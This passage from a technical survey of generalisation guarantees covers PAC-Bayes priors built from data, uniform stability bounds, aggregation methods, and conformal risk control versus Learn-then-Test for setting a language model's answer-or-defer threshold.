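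which is about 0.1% for the twenty-group prior. A guarantee of 1.5% needs a weight of only about $10^{-390}$ on perfect predictors, so a prior that sorted the images into 390 pure groups and labelled them at random would do. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would loosen their conditions. The theorem about what the guarantee depends on applies to both bounds, but the figure of $10^{-11}$ belongs to the basic one.

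For a single tuned parameter the condition is easy to meet. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a guarantee of 3% needs a weight of at least $3 \times 10^{-7}$ on good settings, and a flat prior over a thousand settings gives each one 0.001. If one of them fits the sample perfectly, the bound guarantees that its error is at most 3%. The bound doesn't explain why any of the thousand settings fits so well. For a threshold or a step size, the reason is usually that someone chose a sensible range.

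Deep networks have no comparable sensible range. The usual choice, independent normal weights, is a poor prior for very deep and wide networks, because the output of a network drawn from it hardly depends on the input. Some researchers have instead obtained tight bounds with a prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit that success to the idea about compression, and see the prior as only a way to include that idea in the bound.

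The theorem does not cover some PAC-Bayes bounds. Bounds based on Bernstein's inequality, for instance, also use the variance of the losses, so two priors with the same distribution of empirical risk can lead to different guarantees.

### Priors built from part of the data

If no good prior is available in advance, the user can train on one part of the sample and centre a narrow prior on the result. The posterior may then use all the data, but the bound counts only the examples in the second part. This is valid because the prior does not depend on those examples. The drawback is that the penalty shrinks with the size of the second part instead of the whole sample.

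The same split also allows an ordinary held-out test, which trains only on the first part and estimates the error rate on the second. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two guarantees on fourteen published results at a confidence level of 96.5%. For the held-out guarantee, they treated the test score as the error rate on the second part.

| Data | Examples in the second part | PAC-Bayes guarantee | Held-out guarantee | Test score |
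|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Har | 4,119 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 9 layers | 30,000 | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
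| CIFAR-10 photographs, 15 layers | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The held-out guarantee was better in thirteen of the fourteen cases, by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Electricity was the exception. A tight bound requires a narrow prior, which keeps the posterior close to where it started. Nearly all the learning therefore happens in the first part, and the bound does not explain that learning.

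This also explains why the KL divergence in experiments did not grow with the size of the network, which had puzzled experimenters. By the theorem, the best posterior's divergence is effectively between two distributions of risk, however many weights the network has. A larger network trained on the first part of the data already has a lower error rate on the second part, so there is less to gain from moving the posterior away from the prior.

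When the posterior equals the prior, Langford and Seeger's bound becomes a standard held-out bound plus an extra term of $\ln(2\sqrt{n})/n$. This term hardly matters with 30,000 examples, but with 30 examples and $\delta = 0.1$ it doubles the allowance for chance, since $\ln(2\sqrt{30})$ is 2.4 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 2.3. Yet PAC-Bayes ought to have an advantage on small samples, where setting examples aside hurts most. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial one-dimensional tasks with as few as 30 examples, and tuned both the prior and the form of the bound to the kind of task. The PAC-Bayes guarantees were competitive with a common held-out bound but looser than the sharpest one, which uses the exact binomial distribution.

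### Why use data if you know the distribution?

*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) gives the best reply to the charge that such bounds are really held-out tests. It shows that a data-dependent prior can give a tighter bound than the average posterior $\bar\rho$, which is the ideal but uncomputable choice among priors that don't depend on the training data. A data-dependent prior can therefore do more than approximate $\bar\rho$.

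Let $I$ be the average KL divergence with the ideal prior, and let $I_m$ be the average with the best prior that may also depend on $m$ of the $n$ examples. If those $m$ are a random subset, the data-dependent prior gives the smaller average bound when

$$\frac{I}{n} - \frac{I_m}{n-m} \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

With half the data in each part, $I_m$ has to be less than half of $I$ by a margin of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)$. That can happen if some examples affect the outcome much more than others, in which case it helps to deliberately choose those examples for the prior.

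In one example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass, with step sizes $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions of pure noise, some of which ends up in the weights. Because the steps shrink, the first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance this noise adds to the weights. The ideal prior has to allow for all of this noise and gives a vacuous bound of about 1.1. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15. Knowing the distribution could not replace those examples, because their noise is specific to the sample.

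Dziugaite and colleagues found a similar effect in a fully connected network on MNIST. With a prior centred on the random starting weights, the average error rate on test images was 11.6% and the bound was 30.3%. Using 70% of the data for the prior reduced these to 2.2% and 3.1%.

Defenders of data-dependent priors concede that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should hold out a small test set, but they argue that such a test shows that a predictor generalises without helping to explain why. A data-dependent prior gives a bound on a predictor trained on all the data, and the bound is small only if the later examples barely change the predictor learned from the early ones. This stability is a property of the training procedure, and one could try to derive it from how gradient descent works. But if the prior is trained on the first 70% of the data, stability explains why training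 on the last 30% did no harm, and the critics mostly want to know why the predictor learned from the first 70% generalises.

### One threshold on a line

A second criticism concerns the easy problem of learning an unknown cut-off on the number line that separates points labelled −1 from points labelled +1, without noise. Whatever the distribution of the points, any rule that picks a cut-off consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to have an error rate below 25% on 99% of samples.

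Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that PAC-Bayes bounds of the usual kind cannot establish this. For any sample size, learning procedure and number $N$, however large, there is a noise-free distribution on which every prior, even one that depends on the distribution, has the same problem: at least one sample in sixteen gives either a KL divergence above $N$ or a posterior with a risk above 1/4. If the learner's risk is above 1/4 on at most 1% of samples, the divergence must therefore exceed $N$ on more than 5% of samples.

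The problem appears even in a simple learner that puts the cut-off at the largest example labelled −1. Suppose the points are spread evenly over $M$ possible values, with the true cut-off in the middle. The learned cut-off falls short of the true one by about $M/n$ values on average, so the error rate is about $1/n$. But the posterior puts all its weight on one value. Even the ideal prior has to spread its weight over all the values the learner could have chosen. The average KL divergence is about $\ln(M/n) + 1$, which grows without limit as $M$ does, while the error rate stays the same.

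A learner that rounds its cut-off could avoid the problem on this distribution, so Livni and Moran have to find a bad distribution for each learner. They use Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, to pick a set of points on which the learner's predictions depend almost only on the order of the examples, not on their values. The distribution is uniform on that set, with the true cut-off in the middle.

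To do well, the learner has to predict mostly −1 on the left and mostly +1 on the right, so its probability of predicting +1 must jump noticeably at one or more of the $m$ examples. If one such example moves within the gap between its neighbours, the order is unchanged, so the jump moves with the example and the posterior reveals its position. Someone who draws enough predictors from the posterior can find that position by binary search. The same search on predictors drawn from the prior can't be likely to find the right answer for each of many positions, because the probabilities of ending at different positions add up to at most 1. For most of $k$ possible positions, a posterior that identifies the position must therefore differ from the prior by an amount that grows roughly like $\ln k$.

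NeurIPS reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds exist. According to the meta-review, the authors replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and that the paper's result holds for any class of rules that contains the one-dimensional ones, such as linear classifiers with many inputs. Tightening the bound does not help when the KL divergence is unbounded.

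It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on the number of possible values perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. For $m$ examples, the theorem has force only if that number is still large after taking its logarithm $m$ times. No computer stores numbers precisely enough for that. For the simple learner above, with 64-bit values and 10,000 examples, the average KL divergence is about 36. Langford and Seeger's bound would then be about 0.4%, while the true error rate is about 0.01%. The bound poorly explains why the learner does well, but it is still a usable guarantee.

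Building the prior from half of the data doesn't help this learner. The average divergence falls from 36 to about 18, because half of the time the decisive example is in the second half of the data, which isn't used to build the prior. But the number of examples in the bound also falls, from 10,000 to 5,000.

Two other changes get around the result. One is to give the learner the distribution of the points, though not the labels. It can then choose among only 100 cut-offs that divide the distribution into equal parts, which adds at most about one percentage point of error and limits the KL divergence to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. In Livni and Moran's theorem, the prior may depend on the distribution, but the learner is fixed before the distribution is chosen.

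The other is a prior built from the training sample mixed with a ghost sample, which keeps the simple learner's KL divergence at or below $\ln(2n)$ however many values the points can take. Grünwald and colleagues prove a limit of $d\ln(2n)$ for any class of VC dimension $d$, if the learner breaks ties between equally good rules in a suitable way. If a learner's output depends on only $k$ of its examples, the limit is $k\ln(2n)$. The simple threshold learner has $k = 1$. This is also the most direct reason it generalises, since a rule determined by one example has little room to fit chance patterns in the other 9,999.

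## What it costs to turn an average guarantee into a high-probability one

The threshold learner generalises because almost none of its examples affect the result. Many other methods generalise because of a related property called uniform stability, which means that every example may affect the result, but none affects it much. Research since 2002 on what uniform stability guarantees for a single sample bears on the first question that divides the four views, whether the difference between average and high-probability guarantees is real or comes from weak proofs.

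### Swapping one example

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined uniform stability in 2002. A procedure is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma$ if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and for every point $z$,

$$|\ell(\hat w_S, z) - \ell(\hat w_{S'}, z)| \le \gamma.$$

If the procedure is randomised, $\ell(\hat w_S, z)$ can stand for its average loss over its own random draws.

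Picking the best setting from a grid is unstable. One changed example can make a different setting win, and the two settings may disagree completely about some point, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Drawing a setting at random with the temperature weights is stable, because replacing one example changes each candidate's total loss by at most 1, and the average loss of a draw then changes by at most $1/(2T)$. A temperature of 50 gives $\gamma = 0.01$, and a temperature of 4 gives 0.125. The running example below uses $\gamma = 0.01$ with 10,000 examples, so $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

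The average bound follows from a swap. Draw a sample $S$ and one more example $Z'$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $Z_i$ replaced by $Z'$. Since $Z_i$ and $Z'$ come from the same source, $\ell(\hat w_S, Z')$ and $\ell(\hat w_{S^{(i)}}, Z_i)$ have the same average. Each is the loss of a predictor on an example it was not trained on. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat w_S) - r(\hat w_S)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat w_{S^{(i)}}, Z_i) - \ell(\hat w_S, Z_i)\big] \le \gamma,$$

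because each term compares two predictors whose samples differ in one example. At a temperature of 50, the average generalisation gap is at most 0.01.

### From γ√n to γ

The average bound for the one-inclusion graph algorithm came from a similar swap, but that algorithm could still fail badly on a few samples, because a bad sample could differ from good ones in just one example. Uniform stability rules this out. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most $\gamma$ and the empirical risk by at most $\gamma + 1/n$, so any sample that differs from a bad one in one example is nearly as bad.

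Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this into a high-probability bound with McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent examples strays from its average when no single example can change it much. Here one example can change the gap by at most $2\gamma + 1/n$, so the gap varies at worst like a random walk of $n$ steps of that size, which spreads by about $\sqrt n$ steps. The bound therefore has a stability term of order $\gamma\sqrt{n \ln(1/\delta)}$ and a sampling term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, which is present even for a predictor fixed in advance. When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, the stability term does not shrink as $n$ grows.

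*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) gave the first sign that the factor $\sqrt n$ was an artefact. It proved that the average squared gap is of order $\gamma^2 + 1/n$, without that factor, and reduced the stability term to $\sqrt{\gamma \ln(1/\delta)}$ using ideas from differential privacy, the study of methods that reveal little about any one record. A year later, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reached a term linear in $\gamma$, of order $\gamma \ln n \ln(n/\delta)$, by repeatedly reducing the dataset. Because of the extra logarithms, if $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the 2019 term is smaller than the 2018 term only above about 17 billion examples, ignoring constants.

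Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, found a shorter route that shows where the waste was. For each example $Z_i$, they train with $Z_i$ replaced by a fresh example, and let $g_i$ be the predictor's risk minus its loss on $Z_i$, averaged over the replacement. The sum of the $g_i$ is within $2\gamma n$ of $n$ times the gap. Each $g_i$ has two useful properties:

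- its average over $Z_i$ is zero, whatever the other examples are;
- changing any other example moves it by at most $2\gamma$.

Part of $g_i$ depends on $Z_i$ alone, and these parts add up to the ordinary sampling error. The rest, $h_i$, also depends on the other $n-1$ examples, and its typical size is up to about $\gamma\sqrt n$. The first property makes the $h_i$ nearly uncorrelated, so their sum is typically of order $\sqrt n \times \gamma\sqrt n = \gamma n$, and dividing by $n$ gives a gap of order $\gamma$. If the $h_i$ could all be large with the same sign, their sum would be of order $\gamma n\sqrt n$, and dividing by $n$ would give the 2002 term, $\gamma\sqrt n$.

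To extend this from typical samples to nearly all samples, Bousquet and colleagues bound the average $p$-th power of the sum, with $p$ close to $\ln(1/\delta)$. They split the examples into halves, quarters and so on down to single examples. At each level, the terms within a block are independent once the examples outside the block are fixed, and the level adds about $p\gamma n$ to the bound. The remaining $\ln n$ comes from the number of levels, which is about $\log_2 n$, or 14 for 10,000 examples.

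Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in August 2026, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, by handling all the examples at once. They first treat the case where every example is a coin flip, which requires controlling the expected number of fixed points of a random map on the $2^n$ possible sequences of flips. They prove that this number stays below a constant for every $n$. For general data, they pair each example with an independent copy and flip a coin to decide which of the two to use.

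In November, *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) gave a different proof that also covers examples with unequal influence. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 positions in the sample can change the loss by 0.1 and the rest by 0.001. The earlier bounds use the largest value, 0.1, while the new one uses the root mean square, about 0.01.

The table gives each stability term for $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, with constants dropped.

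| Source | Stability term | 10,000 examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bound | $\gamma$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\ln(n/\delta)$ | 1.1 | 0.039 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
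| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

### With the constants put back

The last row is a statement about rates, and it would be a mistake to read 0.03 as a guarantee. The August paper's explicit bound for a loss in [0,1] is

$$e\left[33\,\gamma \ln\frac{e^2}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{e^2}{\delta}}\right],$$

which is 4.6 in the running example. The 2002 argument, with its own constants, gives 2.5. Both are vacuous. If $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, the August bound overtakes the 2002 one at about 34,000 examples and drops below 1 at about 210,000.

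A cruder method does better here. The November paper includes a bound on the average square with small constants, and for a loss in [0,1] it implies that the root mean square of the gap is at most

$$2\gamma + \sqrt{4\gamma^2 + \frac{1}{4n}} \approx 0.041.$$

Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the gap divides this by $\sqrt\delta$ instead of $\delta$, so the gap is at most 0.18 with 95% confidence. This bound is loose but not vacuous, and it remains smaller than the August bound until $\delta$ falls to roughly one in 100,000. The newer theorems settle how the guarantee weakens as $\delta$ shrinks, but they are not yet the best tool for ten thousand examples and an ordinary confidence level.

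### Whether the factor ln(1/δ) has to be there

Showing that the remaining factor is necessary requires a lower bound. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs a stable learner whose gap is of order $\gamma + 1/\sqrt n$ with constant probability, but it does not settle the case of small $\delta$. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives the first stable learner with a bounded loss whose gap reaches order $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$. The same learning problem works for every $\delta$ down to one exponentially small in $n$. The November paper has a simpler construction that works for every $n$ and every $\delta$.

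In that construction, there are a huge number of features, and each example has each feature with probability 1/2. If some feature is present in more than three quarters of the sample, the learner lowers its loss on all examples with that feature, by $\gamma/2$ for each occurrence above the three-quarters mark, up to a cap. This lowers the loss on at least 75% of the sample but only 50% of new data, so $k$ extra occurrences create a gap of at least $\gamma k/8$. The number of features is chosen so that one of them passes the mark in a few per cent of samples, and each further occurrence reduces the probability by at most a factor of eight. Since the gap grows in proportion to $k$ while its probability shrinks like $8^{-k}$, the gap that occurs with probability $\delta$ is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$.

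With 10,000 examples, this construction needs more than $10^{500}$ features, so such a learner would not arise by accident. Dewasurendra makes the same point about the other construction, and concludes that a better guarantee for a particular optimiser has to use more than its stability, such as the curvature of the loss. The constants are also unsettled, since for small $\delta$ the proven upper and lower bounds on the stability term differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

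### When the algorithm has to change

Exponential weights has an average guarantee of order $1/n$, but no high-probability guarantee of that order holds at any temperature. Getting one for the particular sample drawn requires a different way of mixing the candidates.

Exponential weights judge a mixture by the average empirical risk of its members, plus a KL penalty. For squared loss, this ignores the gain from averaging. Choosing the mixture with the lowest empirical risk counts the whole gain, but also fits noise. Dai and colleagues show that with at least $\sqrt n$ candidates and $n \ge 416$, this choice can have an excess risk of at least $1/\sqrt{48n}$ times the noise variance on more than a quarter of samples. Q-aggregation takes half of each criterion. It chooses the weights $\rho$ that minimise

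$$\tfrac12\, r(f_\rho) + \tfrac12 \sum_k \rho_k\, r(f_k),$$

where $f_\rho$ is the weighted average of the candidates. There can also be a penalty for departing from a prior, but in the version that Lecué and Rigollet analysed, a flat prior makes the penalty constant and leaves no temperature to tune.

Audibert's problem shows the effect. One candidate always predicts +1, the other always predicts −1, and the outcome is +1 on 51% of examples. Q-aggregation minimises $m^2/2 - 2m\bar y + 3/2$, where $m$ is the mixture's prediction and $\bar y$ is the sample mean of the outcomes, so it predicts $2\bar y$. With 10,000 examples, the −1 outcomes outnumber the +1 outcomes by at least 20 on about 1.4% of samples. On those samples, exponential weights at $T = 8$ put nearly all the weight on the wrong candidate, for an excess risk of 0.08, while Q-aggregation predicts a number close to 0, for an excess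 risk of about −0.96. Q-aggregation does worse than the better candidate only if fewer than 26% of the sampled outcomes are +1, which practically never happens.

Audibert's own fix, star estimation, is older. It finds the candidate with the lowest empirical risk, then picks the point with the lowest empirical risk on the line segments joining that candidate to the others. In the two-candidate problem it predicts $\bar y$, which is just as safe. With many candidates, it searches only mixtures of two, which limits how much noise it can fit. It needs no temperature either, but unlike Q-aggregation it does not use a prior.

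### One δ or every δ

Both methods achieve an excess risk of order $\ln(K/\delta)/n$ for every $\delta$ at once, without taking $\delta$ as an input. Other methods are optimal only at a $\delta$ that the user chooses in advance. Two of these, pruned-convex empirical risk minimisation and the midpoint estimator, first discard every candidate whose empirical risk exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold, then combine the rest. The threshold is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

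Høgsgaard and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on Q-aggregation, show why such methods cannot be optimal at every $\delta$. If two candidates are nearly tied, the threshold sometimes removes one that was needed for hedging. With a threshold of $1/\sqrt n$, for example, there are distributions for which at least 2% of samples give an excess risk of at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$ once $n$ is large. For a million examples, that is 0.0005, while the optimal order at that confidence level is about 0.000005. A wider threshold makes these failures rarer but larger. A user who asked for 95% confidence gets the promised guarantee, but the excess risk from the other 5% of samples may be much larger than necessary.

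The same paper compares nine estimators. The first three columns below show whether each has the optimal order for every distribution, and the last shows whether its excess risk shrinks exponentially on a fixed problem as the sample grows.

| Method | On average | At a δ given in advance | At every δ | Exponential on a fixed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest empirical risk | No | No | No | Yes |
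| Exponential weights, constant $T \ge 4$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pruned-convex and midpoint | Open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Progressive mixture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two sequential averages with a variance correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Star estimation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q-aggregation, flat prior, constant penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Star estimation misses the last column because it mixes candidates even when mixing cannot reduce the risk. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin flip and the candidates are "always 1/2" and a rule that predicts 0 or 1 from an irrelevant input. Star estimation then gives the second rule some weight on nearly half of all samples, and its average excess risk is exactly $1/(8n)$.

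A method that is optimal at every $\delta$ is also optimal on average, as integrating the tail shows. Høgsgaard and colleagues leave open whether a method can be optimal on average and at a $\delta$ given in advance, yet not at every $\delta$. The two pruning methods are the obvious test cases, since nobody knows whether they are optimal on average. On the distributions where they fail, they have losses of order $1/\sqrt n$ on a constant fraction of samples, so they can be optimal on average only if gains on other samples cancel those losses, as happens with exponential weights. Setting $\delta = 1/n$ gives them a nearly optimal average bound. With a thousand candidates and 10,000 examples, $\ln K \approx 6.9$ in the average bound becomes $\ln(Kn) \approx 16.1$, which is 2.3 times larger.

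### When the conversion is nearly free

A draw from the exponential weights is stable, but its failures do not contradict the stability theorems, because every high-probability bound on the gap contains a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the failures are of that order too. When a procedure is uniformly stable, an average guarantee of order $1/\sqrt n$ or larger therefore becomes a high-probability one with little loss in rate, since the stability term grows only by a factor of order $\ln(1/\delta)$. An average guarantee of order $1/n$ is smaller than the sampling term, so stability alone does not show that it holds on single samples.

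Suppose the procedure finds the exact minimiser of the empirical risk, and the loss has bounded slope and is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least at some fixed rate). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that the average excess risk is then of order $1/n$. Because the excess risk cannot be negative here, Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound of order $1/(n\delta)$, which is 0.002 for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ if the constants are 1. A direct proof from 2021 gives a bound of order $\ln n \ln(1/\delta)/n$, or 0.0028, which is no improvement at this confidence level. The November paper removes the $\ln n$ for the same algorithm, which gives 0.0003.

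Low noise can also tighten the high-probability bound. The November bound replaces the range of the loss in the sampling term with the loss's variance, so the whole bound is of order $1/n$ when both the risk and $\gamma$ are.

A rough first check when tuning a parameter is to compare the average bound with $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 in the earlier example of a thousand settings and 10,000 examples. The average bound for picking the best setting is 0.019, which is above 0.01, so it can be turned into a high-probability bound with little loss. The average bound for mixing the settings at $T = 4$ is 0.0028, which is too far below 0.01 for this to work.

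## How aggressive a threshold each guarantee allows

Researchers have developed separate methods for choosing thresholds with in-expectation and high-probability guarantees. Running both methods on the same data shows how much the high-probability guarantee restricts the threshold.

Suppose a language model answers a question only when its confidence score is above a threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise passes it to a person. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. The user wants a risk of at most $\alpha = 0.1$ and has 1,000 calibration questions, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. A lower threshold is more aggressive, because the model answers more questions and gives more wrong answers. The same problem arises in deciding when a model should stop reasoning, or how many possible answers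 a system should list to include the right one.

### Conformal risk control

The method for an average guarantee comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It has three steps:

1. For each threshold, add up the losses on the $n$ calibration examples.
2. Add 1, which is the largest loss that the next example could have.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which this total is at most $(n+1)\alpha$.

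The expected loss of the chosen threshold on a new example is then at most $\alpha$, where the expectation is over both the calibration sample and the new example.

The method assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn independently from one source. The method also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any example, and that the highest threshold is safe. The last two assumptions hold here because a higher threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them.

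The proof uses the lowest threshold $\lambda'$ whose average loss over all $n+1$ examples, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$. The choice of $\lambda'$ treats the examples alike, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The user can't see the new example's loss and counts it as 1, so the threshold they choose is never below $\lambda'$. Because a higher threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss at the user's threshold is also at most $\alpha$.

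If the examples are independent and a loss is unlikely to jump at any given threshold, the average risk is also at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$, so very little of the allowed risk goes unused.

### Learn-then-Test

The high-probability method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, and treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The version with a fixed order works as follows:

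1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the thresholds from the most cautious to the boldest.
2. For each threshold, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk is above $\alpha$. If the hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, for every $u$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value $e^{-2n(\alpha - r)^2}$ when the calibration risk $r$ is below $\alpha$, and 1 otherwise.
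3. Go down the list for as long as the p-value is at most $\delta$. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The risk of the chosen threshold is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The examples must be independent draws from one source, but the loss may go up or down as the threshold rises.

The user can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first threshold on the list whose true risk is above $\alpha$ passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. That threshold's place on the list depends on the source and the order, not on the sample, so there is no selection to correct for. The bound $\delta$ is the same for a thousand thresholds as for one. The user may also use the same data to choose among the thresholds that passed.

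### One thousand questions

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, conformal risk control requires the total loss plus 1 to be at most 100.1. The model can therefore give 99 wrong answers on the calibration questions, a calibration risk of 0.099. For Learn-then-Test with Hoeffding's inequality and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is

$$0.1 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.066.$$

To see how many questions each limit lets the model answer, suppose its error rate rises linearly from 0 on the question it is most confident about to 40% on the one it is least confident about. If it answers only the share $a$ it is most confident about, it gets $0.2a^2$ of all questions wrong. Someone who knew this could let it answer about 71% of questions while keeping the risk at 0.1. The table shows what each method allows on a typical sample, and how often the true risk ends up above 0.1 when the grid of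 thresholds is fine.

| Method | Wrong calibration answers allowed | Questions answered | Samples with a true risk above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 70% | 48% |
| Learn-then-Test, exact binomial p-value | 87 | 66% | 9% |
| Learn-then-Test, Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value | 82 | 64% | 3% |
| Learn-then-Test, Hoeffding p-value | 66 | 57% | 0.01% |
| Hoeffding p-value, $\delta$ split among 1,000 thresholds | 32 | 40% | practically 0% |

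The exact binomial p-value applies only to losses of 0 or 1. For other bounded losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of the p-values given by the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities.

Of the 33 wrong answers separating 99 from 66, 21 are due to the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality and 12 to moving from an average guarantee to 90% confidence. The user allowed a failure rate of one sample in ten, but with Hoeffding's inequality the rate was one in ten thousand. A sharper test has a failure rate closer to the one allowed. In an image-classification experiment with $\delta = 0.1$, a method related to fixed-order testing missed its targets on 10% of 1,000 random splits.

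### Where the remaining difference comes from

At a threshold with a true risk of 0.1, the calibration risk on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Conformal risk control adds one extra loss to account for the unseen example, which lowers the limit on calibration risk by only about a tenth of that standard deviation. This is too small to protect against an unusually easy calibration set, which leads to a threshold that is too low. The guarantee still holds on average because hard calibration sets lead to thresholds that are too high, but one calibration set in ten gives a true risk above 0.112.

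*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) expresses both rules in terms of one random quantity, $L^+$. It gives the $n$ calibration losses and one worst-case loss random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely. The weighted total $L^+$ describes how large the true risk could plausibly be, given the losses in this sample. Its mean is the sum of the calibration losses plus 1, divided by $n+1$, and conformal risk control requires this mean to be at most $\alpha$. A more cautious user can require that $L^+$ is at most $\alpha$ with 90% probability. For losses of 0 or 1, this stricter rule allows 87 wrong answers, the same as the exact binomial test.

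The spread also appears on real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that marks polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits would exceed the target, although part of the spread comes from measuring each miss rate on only 781 test images.

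A user of conformal risk control therefore has a nearly even chance of deploying a threshold that misses the target, usually by a small amount. This matters less to someone who calibrates many systems than to someone who will use one threshold for years. The second user has more reason to choose Learn-then-Test and give up 4% of the questions, although the method sometimes certifies no threshold.

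### Picking the lowest calibration risk

Many people use neither method. They choose the setting with the lowest calibration risk and treat that number as its true risk, which leads to selection bias. Suppose twelve unrelated settings all have a true risk of 0.21 and the target is 0.2. With 1,000 calibration examples, there is about a 95% chance that at least one appears to meet the target.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares choosing the setting with the lowest calibration risk to using Learn-then-Test, on a classifier of clothing images. The twelve settings combined three input sizes with four regularisation strengths, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ were both 0.2. Over 100 random splits of the data, the setting with the lowest calibration risk exceeded the target risk in 53% of runs. Learn-then-Test, with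 Hoeffding p-values and $\delta$ split among the twelve settings, exceeded it in 3%.

The improvement came only from runs where Learn-then-Test certified nothing, which must have been at least half of all runs. In the other runs both methods chose the same setting, because in this experiment Learn-then-Test also kept the setting with the lowest calibration risk if it passed its test, and that setting passes whenever any does. The 53% also depends on the conditions. In the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone report in full, with 10,000 calibration images, both methods picked the same setting, with a calibration risk of 0.161. With that much data, selection bias among twelve settings is far too small for the true risk to be above 0.2.

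### When a more cautious threshold is riskier

A user may care more about the error rate among the questions the model answers than about wrong answers as a share of all questions. Raising the threshold can increase this rate. Suppose the model answers ten questions and gets one wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a higher threshold removes five of the correct answers, the rate rises to 20%.

If the loss is not monotone in the threshold, the proof for conformal risk control fails at its last step, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average risk can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss. When losses at different thresholds vary independently, a long enough list of thresholds will contain one that looks safe by luck, and the rule will choose it. One repair is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee,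 but the chosen threshold is needlessly cautious unless the loss was already close to monotone.

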